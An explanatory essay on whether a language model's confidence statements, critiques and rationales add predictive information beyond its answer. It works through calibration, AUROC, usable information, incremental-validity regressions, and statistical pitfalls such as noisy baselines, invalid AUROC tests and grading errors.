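# Do a language model's confidence, critiques, rationales and self-reports say more than its answer?

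## What would it mean for a model's comment on its own answer to add information?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. People use these models to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and grade other people's work. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and nobody has time to check them all. A common remedy is to ask the model how sure it is, what could be wrong with its answer, and why it chose that answer.

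Researchers disagree about how useful the replies are. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature, in which some studies conclude that models have a form of metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and others that models are still far from giving useful confidence judgments. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) attributes part of the disagreement to the variety of methods used.

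Does a model's comment on its answer help a reader predict anything better than they could from the answer alone? This narrower question is easier to settle, and it doesn't require a view on whether models introspect.

The primary answer is the output the user asked for, which may be a chosen option, a solution, a verdict or an action. An auxiliary output is anything else the model says about that answer. The baseline is the information the reader has before seeing the auxiliary output. The target is what the reader wants to predict with the auxiliary output, usually whether the primary answer is right.

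### One answer and the signals around it

One example prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The prompt lists five answers of the kind a model gives when asked the same question repeatedly: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. Jefferson is correct. Suppose the user saw only one of these answers, James Monroe.

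The model could add several kinds of comment to this primary answer. It could state its confidence, say a 70% chance that Monroe is right. It could offer a critique ("Monroe was the fifth president") or a rationale ("Monroe directly succeeded John Adams, the second president"). It could also rate the answer on another quality, e.g. eight out of ten for clarity, or admit that it had guessed. A reader who trusted the critique would be almost sure that the answer was wrong. The rationale is false and supports a false answer. Auxiliary outputs vary widely, and researchers have so far mostly measured the simplest kind, confidence.

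Confidence comes in several forms, depending on where one reads it. Stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase the model writes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method to get it. After each answer, the experimenters send the same model a message asking for only a probability between 0 and 1, and they drop any reply from which their program cannot extract a valid number.

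Token-probability confidence needs no further question. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. Suppose "James" had probability 0.30 and "Monroe", once "James" was on the page, had 0.90. The whole answer then had probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Multiplying punishes long answers, so many researchers average instead. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the mean of the logarithms over the L tokens of the answer:

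(1/L) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

For "James Monroe" this is about −0.65 in natural logarithms, or a probability of 0.52 per token. Both 0.27 and 0.52 measure how readily the model produces this particular string, not the chance that Monroe was the third president. A model may also split its probability among several wordings of the same fact. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Multiple-choice questions with lettered options avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter.

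P(True) avoids the problem of wording in another way. The experimenter shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" before the model writes anything. If "true" has probability 0.12 and "false" 0.28, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(True) is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method and found that it worked considerably better on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five sampled answers for comparison, which is why their example about the third president lists five names.

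The five names also provide a measure of confidence by themselves. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer, which here is two in five for Jefferson and one in five for Monroe. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which sampled many lines of reasoning and kept the most common conclusion to get better answers. Using the share as a measure of confidence required little more. Sampling takes a lot of compute, since every sample is another run of the model, and with free-form answers someone has to decide which ones mean the same. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) uses a language model to decide this.

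### Calibration and AUROC

Given a pile of answers with a confidence attached to each, researchers usually check two properties.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 70% confidence to a thousand answers and 700 of them are right, it is calibrated at 70%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is a perfect score. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps.

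AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a well-calibrated model that halved all its percentages would keep its AUROC but lose its calibration. Some papers also report the Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

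Researchers have long known that well-calibrated confidence can be useless. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) cites the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Cacioli makes the same point with two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them, so its ECE is near zero. Model B is right on 80% of questions, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse because its confidence is too high on average, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every wrong answer by its 60% confidence.

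The two properties can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini further training in reporting its confidence. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.53, which is close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, to 0.76, which is fairly good. Its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed across their tests.

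AUROC is better than calibration for judging whether a model's comment adds information, but neither measure takes into account what the reader could already tell from the answer.

### A thousand yes/no answers

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes/no questions. It answered "yes" 500 times and was right 400 times, and it answered "no" 500 times and was right 300 times. A reader who knows this record knows that the model's "yes" answers are more reliable than its "no" answers.

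Now the model adds a confidence of "80%" to every "yes" and "60%" to every "no". Call this the 80/60 report. It is perfectly calibrated, since 400 of the 500 "yes" answers and 300 of the 500 "no" answers are right. Its AUROC is also above chance. The 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones form 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 80,000 of these pairs. The two confidences are equal in another 100,000, and each of those pairs counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 130,000 out of 210,000, or 0.62.

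But the reader learns nothing from the model's stated confidence, because anyone who has the record can write "80%" next to a "yes" without the model's help. The 0.62 comes entirely from the difference between yeses and noes, which the reader could already see from the answers.

Suppose instead that the model marks each answer "high" or "low", with these results:

| Answer | Report | Number | Right | Share right | Uncertainty left (bits) |
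|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 250 | 240 | 96% | 0.24 |
| yes | low | 250 | 160 | 64% | 0.94 |
| no | high | 250 | 190 | 76% | 0.80 |
| no | low | 250 | 110 | 44% | 0.99 |

A reader who can accept only 500 answers and has just the record to go by will accept the "yes" answers and be right 80% of the time. With the high/low report, she can instead accept the 500 answers marked "high" and be right 86% of the time. She can also read each "no" marked "low" as a "yes", because those answers are wrong more often than right. This raises the total number of right answers from 700 to 730.

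To put one number on the gain, one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. If an answer has probability p of being right, the uncertainty about whether it is right is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

in bits. A fifty-fifty case has one bit of uncertainty and a certain one has none. The last column of the table gives h for each row.

Write C for whether the answer is correct, A for the answer and R for the report. Before the report, the reader faces h(0.8) = 0.722 bits after a "yes" and h(0.6) = 0.971 bits after a "no". Half the answers are of each sort, so the average, H(C | A), is 0.846 bits. After the report she faces one of the four rows of the table, all equally common, and the average of the last column, H(C | A, R), is 0.742 bits. The difference is the conditional mutual information between correctness and report, given the answer:

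I(C; R | A) = H(C | A) − H(C | A, R) = 0.846 − 0.742 = 0.104

The high/low report adds about 0.10 bits of information per answer. The 80/60 report adds no information, because it leaves the uncertainty at 0.846 bits. A report that always correctly indicated whether the answer was right would add the full 0.846 bits.

A tenth of a bit is an ordinary size for this kind of measurement. Dayan works through the results of one participant in a vision experiment, who judged whether a briefly shown pattern tilted left or right. The participant was right in 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about correctness. The confidence ratings, divided into high and low, removed 0.094 bits of that uncertainty. That figure covers left and right answers together. Dayan notes that it can also be computed separately for each response, and *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*,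 which tests his measures on a face-matching task, writes the formula in that form. Conditioning on the response is what distinguishes the high/low report from the 80/60 report.

Most published figures for language models do not condition on the answer. Cacioli measured how much token-probability confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, using four open models of seven to nine billion parameters that answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The reduction ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base version of Llama-3. These figures are relative to knowing only the model's overall accuracy, and a reader who has seen the question and the answer already knows more than that. By this weaker standard, even the 80/60 report carries 0.035 bits about correctness, although the yes or no answer already provides all of that information.

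### The same model wrote both

There is a general argument that a model's comment on its own answer cannot add information. The same model produced both, and everything it had to contribute went into the answer, so the comment can only repeat what is already there.

The argument has a respectable theorem behind it, the data-processing inequality. In the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, for any function t,

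I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, no computation on X can increase the information that X carries about Y. Here X is the primary answer, Y is its correctness, and t is any rule that turns the answer into a report, so the report cannot carry more information about correctness than the answer does. A reader who has the answer could apply t herself, so the report gives her no further information about correctness, that is, I(C; R | A) = 0. The 80/60 report is an example, since its rule is a two-line table. The same holds if the rule includes random choices, as long as they are unrelated to the truth.

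The theorem therefore implies that if a model sees only the answer "James Monroe", without the question or any trace of how the answer was produced, its comments can't add any information to that answer.

When a model comments on its own answer, it almost always has information that the answer doesn't show, including the question and its own internal states. For example, the answer "James Monroe" looks the same whether the model gave "James" a probability of 0.30 or 0.99.

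Dayan's simulation shows how much this can matter. An "actor" receives a noisy signal about something that is either −1 or +1 and answers with the signal's sign. A "rater", who for Dayan is the same individual in another role, then says how likely the answer is to be right. In his worked case, the actor is right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. Both possible answers are equally reliable, so the answer itself doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and any information the rater provides about it is new. A rater with only the actor's evidence still adds 0.052 bits, because it can report how far the signal was from zero, while the answer gives only the sign. A rater that also receives noisy evidence of its own after the answer adds 0.10 bits, and one with good evidence of its own adds 0.62 bits.

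That is a simulation, and a language model might in principle work like the lookup table instead. To find out, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activations of several models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They concentrated on the line break directly after the answer. In one experiment, they took the activations at that point from a question on which the model had reported low confidence and inserted them at the same point in a question on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the second question and its answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. In another experiment, they prevented the model from attending to the question and the answer while it wrote its confidence. This had little effect, no more than a control intervention did. The model had apparently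 formed an assessment just after the answer and retrieved it when asked for its confidence.

This assessment was not a simple copy of the token probabilities either. Six measures based on them explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. These percentages describe what predicts the model's stated confidence, so they leave open whether the part that token probabilities miss is related to correctness. In the same experiments, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of the average token probability. The work does show that stated confidence can draw on internal states that nobody could read off the answer.

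The objection applies again, however, if the baseline is the question Q together with the answer A. The activations of such a model depend only on the preceding text, and Kumaran and colleagues recovered the same internal states by pasting finished answers into a new prompt. A reader who has the question, the answer and a copy of the model could therefore run the model and produce the report herself. Apart from some random choices, the report is a computation on things she already has, so the data-processing inequality again gives I(C; R | Q, A) = 0.

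A reader of unlimited ability would not even need the copy of the model. The question about the third president has one right answer, so the question and the words "James Monroe" together determine whether the answer is correct. This means H(C | Q, A) = 0, and no uncertainty is left for any report to remove. The reader would work out that the right answer is Jefferson, and no critique, even an expert's, would add information.

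Real readers do learn from critiques and experts, and this is consistent with the theorem. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) puts it, the inequality concerns random variables "under a specified joint distribution", and additional computation can improve access to information without violating the inequality. Claude Shannon's classical definition of information doesn't account for the work a reader must do to get at it.

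### Information that a reader can use

Xu and colleagues set out to account for that work. Their opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else without the key, they look like noise. Decrypting the messages makes them useful, even though it adds no Shannon information.

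Their remedy is to say in advance what the reader can do. Let V be a set of prediction rules, each of which takes whatever the reader sees and returns probabilities for the target. V could hold all the rules that a certain type of regression can express, or all the rules that a neural network of a given size can learn. The definition then goes in two steps. The uncertainty that remains about the target Y for this reader, after seeing X, is the smallest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened:

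H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

The usable information in X is the drop in that uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, these become ordinary entropy and mutual information. All the information in the encrypted messages then counts, because the reader again has unlimited ability. For any smaller V, the data-processing inequality can fail, by design. In an example from Xu and colleagues, t is decryption and V is a family of ordinary language-processing programs. The encrypted text carries almost no usable information about its topic until t decrypts it.

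A model's comment on its answer can help in the same way. A capable reader could work out the truth from the question about the third president, but a critique stating that Monroe was the fifth president spares the reader that work.

The comparison with a baseline needs one more piece, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied. With B for the baseline, R for the report and C for correctness as before, the usable information that the report adds is

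I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, R)

To estimate this quantity, researchers train one predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and report together, then compare how well they do on fresh cases. The predictor is often a regression. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) later used the same quantity to score written rationales, and it is still used, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

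The information a report adds is the difference between how well a predictor does with the baseline and the report together and how well it does with the baseline alone. Testing the report and the baseline separately and subtracting the scores can understate this, because the report on its own may lack information that the reader already has from the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues show the problem in a study of which layers of a language model hold grammatical information, where the baseline was the information in the bare word. When they subtracted separate scores, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of a model called RoBERTa. When they gave the baseline to both predictors, they found that only the part available from the bare word had faded. Subtraction also gives too low a figure for the thousand yes/no answers. The words "high" and "low" alone carry 0.091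 bits about correctness and the answers alone carry 0.035, so subtraction gives 0.057 (after rounding), while the report actually adds 0.104 bits.

Because the definition includes the reader, the same report can add different amounts of information for different people. The 0.10 bits apply to a reader who cannot judge the questions at all. If a reader can settle half of them for certain, and the report is equally good on both halves, it adds only about 0.05 bits, because that reader has nothing left to learn about half the questions. For a reader who can settle all of them, it adds zero bits.

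A report can even make a reader's predictions worse. Suppose the model writes "99%" where it would have written "high", and "90%" where it would have written "low". A reader who has kept a record will treat the two figures as labels and still gain 0.10 bits. But answers at "99%" are right only 86% of the time, and answers at "90%" only 54% of the time, so a reader who takes the figures at face value incurs an average logarithmic penalty of 1.28 bits per answer. Ignoring the report and relying on the record of yeses and noes would have reduced the penalty to 0.85 bits. Calibration therefore matters a great deal to readers who cannot correct for its absence. Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every V to include the option of ignoring what one sees, but human readers do not always use that option.

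The amount of information now depends on the choice of V as well as on the report. Xu and colleagues point out that a very rich family of rules can overfit, picking up accidents of the data, while a very poor one may miss a real relationship. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct. An experiment may therefore find that a report adds nothing only because the predictor was too crude to use it.

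### Naming the baseline, the target and the reader

It follows that a bare statement such as "the model's confidence is informative" is incomplete. Informative beyond what, about what, and to whom?

Whether a model's comment adds information can depend entirely on the baseline it is compared with. In the training that helped GPT-4.1-mini so much, Steyvers and colleagues sampled the model many times per question, measured its self-consistency, and converted that into a calibrated probability to use as the training target. The resulting confidence is informative to a user who has only one answer. A user who has already drawn the samples may learn little from it, because the model was trained to reproduce a probability computed from such samples.

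A model's confidence can be about a particular answer or about the question, and the two are easy to confuse. Kadavath and colleagues call the first P(True), the probability that that answer is right. They call the second P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer the question correctly when it samples an answer. In the example about the third president, two of the five samples were right. A report of 40% would then be about right as a prediction for the question but a poor one for "James Monroe", which is wrong.

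Even when everyone agrees that the target is correctness, answers can be marked wrongly. Cacioli had to revise his results in July 2026 because his automatic scorer had been rejecting correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence. Compared with human judgments, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the labels, the share of uncertainty that Mistral's token probabilities removed on TriviaQA fell from 33% to 21%, and Mistral dropped from first to third among the four models, even though its confidence scores had not changed.

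The reader may be a person, a regression with two inputs or another language model. It may or may not have the question, a record of past performance and the ability to check the answer. For the thousand yes/no answers, the complete claim is that the high/low report adds 0.10 bits about whether an answer is right, beyond the yes or no itself, for a reader who cannot judge the questions but knows how often each combination of answer and report has been right before.

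## How is added predictive value measured?

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, for example when deciding whether a long personality test would improve predictions already based on patient interviews. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest called this kind of improvement incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) reviews the idea and forty years of attempts to apply it. Sechrest thought a test should predict better than the information a clinic collects anyway, not just better than chance. At a minimum, that information would be a short case history, some biographical facts and a brief interview. Ideally the test would also predict better than simpler and cheaper tests.

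For a long time, few researchers checked whether additional information improved predictions. A 1984 review by the psychologist Howard Garb found only 32 studies that met its criteria. In those studies, biographical data and some tests improved predictions about adult patients, but adding a videotape of an interview to the transcript did not. The tape must have contained a good deal about the patient, but apparently little that helped judges who already had the transcript. Similarly, a model's comment on its own answer may contain a good deal of information but add little to what can be predicted from the answer.

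Hunsley and Meyer distinguish three kinds of research. Some researchers add the test score to a statistical equation and check whether the equation predicts better. Others have people make judgments with and without the test results. A third group checks whether a new test adds anything to existing tests of the same trait. In an early study of people's judgments, six hospital residents diagnosed thirteen neurological patients and saw personality test results for half the cases. Their diagnoses were more accurate with the test, but the study was too small to settle much. The methods below use a fitted equation instead of human judges.

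### Two regressions

The researcher starts with a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. For each one she records the baseline and the auxiliary output. She then fits a logistic regression, which converts measurements into a probability p that an answer is right. It works with the odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. For the thousand yes/no answers of the previous section, the baseline is the answer itself. With A = 1 for "yes" and A = 0 for "no", the first regression is

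log (p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Here they are b₀ = 0.41 and b₁ = 0.98, which give probabilities of 60% for a "no" and 80% for a "yes", matching the rates in the record.

The second regression adds the high/low report, with R = 1 for "high":

log (p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂R + b₃AR

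The last term allows "high" to mean more after a "yes" than after a "no". This regression has four coefficients for four groups of answers, so it reproduces the four shares in the previous section's table exactly.

The researcher compares the two fits by their log-likelihoods. She takes the natural logarithm of p for every right answer and of 1 − p for every wrong one, then adds them up. The total is −586.7 for the first regression and −514.6 for the second. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 144.

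Even a column of random numbers would improve the fit a little, because it would correlate slightly with the outcomes by chance. The likelihood-ratio test therefore compares 144 with the values a useless report would produce. In a large sample, the statistic for a useless report follows the chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are new coefficients. With two new coefficients, it averages 2, exceeds 5.99 one time in twenty, and exceeds 144 less than once in 10³¹ times.

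The statistic also has a direct connection to the information measure. The gain in log-likelihood per answer is the added information in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For n answers, then,

statistic = 2 × n × ln 2 × gain in bits = 2 × 1,000 × 0.693 × 0.104 ≈ 144

If the researcher leaves out the AR term, the regression assumes that "high" shifts the odds by the same factor after either answer. The statistic falls to 134 on one degree of freedom, or 0.097 bits, because this simpler regression doesn't capture quite all the information in the same report. A researcher who suspects that the regression is too crude can try a more flexible predictor. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* when combining three kinds of confidence, and the flexible version did slightly worse than the plain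 regression.

### Significance and size

That formula multiplies sample size by added information. A report that adds only 0.001 bits will have an unremarkable statistic of about 1.4 in 1,000 answers, but about 139 in 100,000 answers. The second figure is almost as high as the high/low report's 144, although that report is a hundred times as informative. Conversely, the high/low report's proportions in a sample of 40 answers would give a statistic of 5.8, just short of the usual significance threshold. A p-value therefore doesn't measure how much information a report adds.

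Log loss, the average logarithmic penalty from the previous section, is the most direct such measure. Adding the high/low report reduces it from 0.587 to 0.515 in natural units, which is the same gain of 0.104 bits. Papers on language models more often report the gain in AUROC. The researcher ranks the answers by the probability from each regression and computes the AUROC of each ranking. Adding the report to the answer raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75.

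The AUROC of a report used alone is a poor guide to this gain. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used a baseline score based on how closely a model's written reasoning approached one of the answer options. On medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 alone and added 0.002 to the baseline's AUROC. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.738 alone and added 0.112.

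Base rates also limit the gain. Hunsley and Meyer cite a warning from the psychologist Anne Anastasi that even a valid test adds very little when the event it predicts is very rare or very common. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the total uncertainty about correctness is 0.08 bits per answer, so a report can add at most that much.

All these figures are too favourable if the researcher computes them on the same answers she used for fitting. Each useless coefficient raises the log-likelihood of those answers by about 0.7 bits on average, so ten useless measures fitted to 100 answers will seem to add about 0.07 bits per answer, which is not far below the real gain of the high/low report. The usual protection is cross-validation. The researcher divides the answers into, for example, five parts (folds), fits both regressions on four of them and predicts the fifth, repeating this until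 every answer has a prediction. Each time, she must refit everything she learns from the data, including any rescaling of the measures. On held-out answers, a useless report tends to make the log loss slightly worse, so the gain can be negative.

### Residuals and shares

Residualisation removes the part of the report that the baseline predicts and tests the rest. Suppose that answers with a token probability of 0.6 usually come with a stated confidence of 82. If the model writes 90 for one of them, the residual is +8. The researcher then checks whether answers with higher residuals are right more often. The 80/60 report just restates the yes or no, so all its residuals are zero. The high/low report keeps its own AUROC of 0.69 because "high" and "low" are equally common after both answers.

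In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities predict, removes the part of token probabilities that stated confidence predicts, and tests what remains of each (the residuals). Testing both helps to detect cases in which one measure contains nearly everything useful in the other. To see how much the results depend on the particular questions, he uses the bootstrap, drawing a thousand new samples from his questions with replacement and repeating the whole calculation on each, including the step that produces the residuals.

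A linear regression removes only the straight-line part of the relation between stated confidence and token probability. If stated confidence rises steeply at low token probabilities and hardly at all at high ones, the residual still contains some information from the baseline, which may be mistaken for new information.

Kumaran also divides the explained variation into unique and shared parts. Logistic regression has no variance in the ordinary sense, so he uses a substitute, McFadden's R²:

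R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression) / (log-likelihood with no predictors)

For the thousand answers, R² is 0.040 with the answer alone, 0.104 with the report alone and 0.158 with both. The part unique to the report is the drop in R² when the report is removed from the full regression, 0.158 − 0.040 = 0.118. The part unique to the answer is 0.158 − 0.104 = 0.054. The shared part is the remainder, 0.158 − 0.118 − 0.054 = −0.014.

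A negative share is valid and means that the answer and the report explain more variation together than the sum of what each explains alone. The report's unique part is 75% of the total explained variation here, but the report would be useless in practice if that total were only 0.01. Kumaran warns that R² can't be compared between targets with different base rates, so he also reports AUROC.

### Weak and noisy baselines

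Whether a report seems to add information depends on what the baseline includes. The 80/60 report has a likelihood-ratio statistic of 48 on one degree of freedom if the baseline omits the yes-or-no answer, and zero if the baseline includes it. Omissions are less obvious in real cases. Models tend to answer easy questions correctly and with high confidence, so a report may only identify the easy questions. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues checked for this by residualising their measures on each question's difficulty, estimated without the model under test. Sechrest's standard suggests a similar baseline for language models: the answer, its length, the subject, the question's difficulty for other models, and the token probabilities where they are available.

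A baseline can also include the right variable but measure it badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both go up on hot days. Over 120 days the correlation between them was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 when the researchers controlled for the recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, the correlation was still 0.33. These ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation with this weaker control, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths beyond heat 92% of the time.

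The same thing can happen with a model's confidence. Suppose a model forms one internal assessment of each answer, either solid or shaky. Half its answers are solid and right 90% of the time, and the other half are shaky and right 50% of the time. The researcher can't see the assessment, but she has a reading from the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence. Each matches the assessment in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent.

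| Token reading | Stated confidence | Share of answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 34% | 88% |
| high | low | 16% | 70% |
| low | high | 16% | 70% |
| low | low | 34% | 52% |

By construction, the stated confidence carries information about correctness only through the assessment. It still adds 0.026 bits to the token reading, because both are noisy readings of the assessment and combining them gives a better estimate than either alone. The likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 36 for 1,000 answers and about 359 for 10,000.

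If the token reading is all that a user will ever have, the gain is real and the user should take it. But the researcher should not conclude that the model draws on further knowledge when it states its confidence, because a second token reading of the same quality would have added the same 0.026 bits.

Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples make this mistake more likely, because they give the regression more power to detect the leftover association. With correlations of 0.3, a reliability of 0.4 and 3,000 cases, the test wrongly indicated added value 48% of the time. With 30,000 cases and correlations of 0.2, the rate was 76%. Raising the reliability to 0.8 reduced these rates to 16% and 25%, still far above the nominal 5%. The error rate was usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

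Their remedy is structural equation modelling, which estimates the noise in a measure, ideally from several measurements of the same thing, and adjusts for that noise. A post on the PLOS blog about their work explains that researchers with only one measurement can still calculate how reliable it would have to be for their conclusion to hold.

With language models, researchers can sometimes reduce the noise, for example by measuring self-consistency with more samples. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the share of samples with that answer has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points with five samples and 7 points with fifty. A stated confidence that adds predictive value to self-consistency measured from five samples may therefore add none when fifty are used.

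Noise in the baseline also makes the report seem to add more than it does, so in this respect a finding that the report adds nothing is more convincing than a finding that it adds something. Noise in the report, however, can hide a real contribution.

### Tests that compare two AUROCs

The standard way to get a p-value for a gain in AUROC is a test by DeLong and colleagues, which compares two AUROCs measured on the same cases. It often disagrees with the likelihood-ratio test. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study in which body mass index improved a regression for high-grade prostate cancer with a p-value of 0.001. The AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.725, with a p-value of 0.6.

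Vickers and colleagues simulated adding a new measure to a regression, with 500 cases per simulation. When the measure was useless, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly found an improvement about 5% of the time, as it should. The DeLong test did so less than 0.6% of the time, but it also missed real effects. In one setting with a useful new measure, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in 91% of simulations and the DeLong test in 36%. The regressions were nested, i.e. the larger one contained everything in the smaller, and the researchers tested them on the same data they had used for fitting. They suspect that this inflates both AUROCs in a correlated way, which the DeLong test doesn't account for.

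Cross-validation removes the inflation, but the results from different folds are not independent, because each fold serves as test data once and as training data in all the other rounds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of predictors that were equally good by design. The two most common tests on fold results, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test, gave a significant difference about 19% of the time, against a nominal 5%. When the cross-validation was repeated 30 times with new divisions of the same data, the rate rose to 77%, because the tests treated every repetition as new evidence. On one dataset the DeLong test had false-alarm rates of 21% and 77%. Of 210 biomedical studies in high-impact journals, 204 had used a test that ignores the dependence between folds.

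The DeLong test therefore detects too few improvements in one common use and too many in another. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that both uses violate the test's assumption that both predictors were finished beforehand and that the test cases are an independent sample. Researchers with enough answers can meet this assumption by setting some aside for testing. Otherwise, Vickers and colleagues soundly advise testing the new measure once, in the regression, then reporting the gain in AUROC descriptively on cross-validated or independent data, and finally asking whether the measure would change any decisions.

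### Problems in the data

Grading errors usually weaken a real effect. If a grader marks a random tenth of the thousand answers wrongly, the gain from the high/low report falls from 0.104 to 0.056 bits. Systematic grading errors can also create a false effect. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, withdrew a result for this reason. In April 2026 he had reported a correlation of −0.80 between confidence and correctness for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In one part of the test, the model had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions. The software had recorded each refusal as a confident answer, and the grader had marked it wrong. The corrected version of November 2026 leaves that part out and reports a correlation of 0.03.

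The same part of the test graded answers by matching text. Of the 168 answers marked wrong across all the models, 83 turned out to be right but in another notation, such as "(1+√5)/2" where the key had "golden ratio". A separate, stricter regrade put the number at 73. In a different dataset, the software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the reply, which happened for 980 of one model's 1,500 answers.

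Some models give nearly the same report every time. In one of Kumaran's tests, more than 98% of a model's numerical confidences were 100. If the rest all had one other value, the confidences could carry at most 0.14 bits per answer. A null result from such a report is weak evidence about what the model knows, so the researcher should try asking in another way before drawing a conclusion.

Good models make few errors, which limits how many predictors a regression can reliably include. Kumaran required at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, enough for five predictors by that rule.

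Repeated questions make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions and, in the extreme case, all ten answers and reports for a question are identical. If the regression counts these as 1,000 independent cases, every likelihood-ratio statistic is ten times too large. A report that adds no predictive value, entered with two coefficients, would then appear significant at the 5% level 74% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold and resampling whole questions in the bootstrap.

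### A screen to run first

Cacioli proposes a quick check for confidence signals that are unfit for further analysis. The idea comes from clinical personality tests, where psychologists look for people who answered "true" to everything before they interpret any scores. The screen needs only a count of high and low confidence among right and wrong answers:

1. Remove questions the model did not answer and values that the software supplied, and report how many there were.
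2. If the model gave low confidence to at least 50% of its right answers, flag blanket withdrawal.
3. If it gave high confidence to at least 95% of its errors, flag blanket confidence.
4. If low confidence was more common on right answers than on errors, flag inversion.

A flagged signal is judged Invalid if a confidence interval supports the flag, and Indeterminate if not. For a signal to be judged Valid, low confidence must also be measurably more common on errors than on correct answers. Cacioli added this condition after the earlier version passed a random signal about half the time in simulations.

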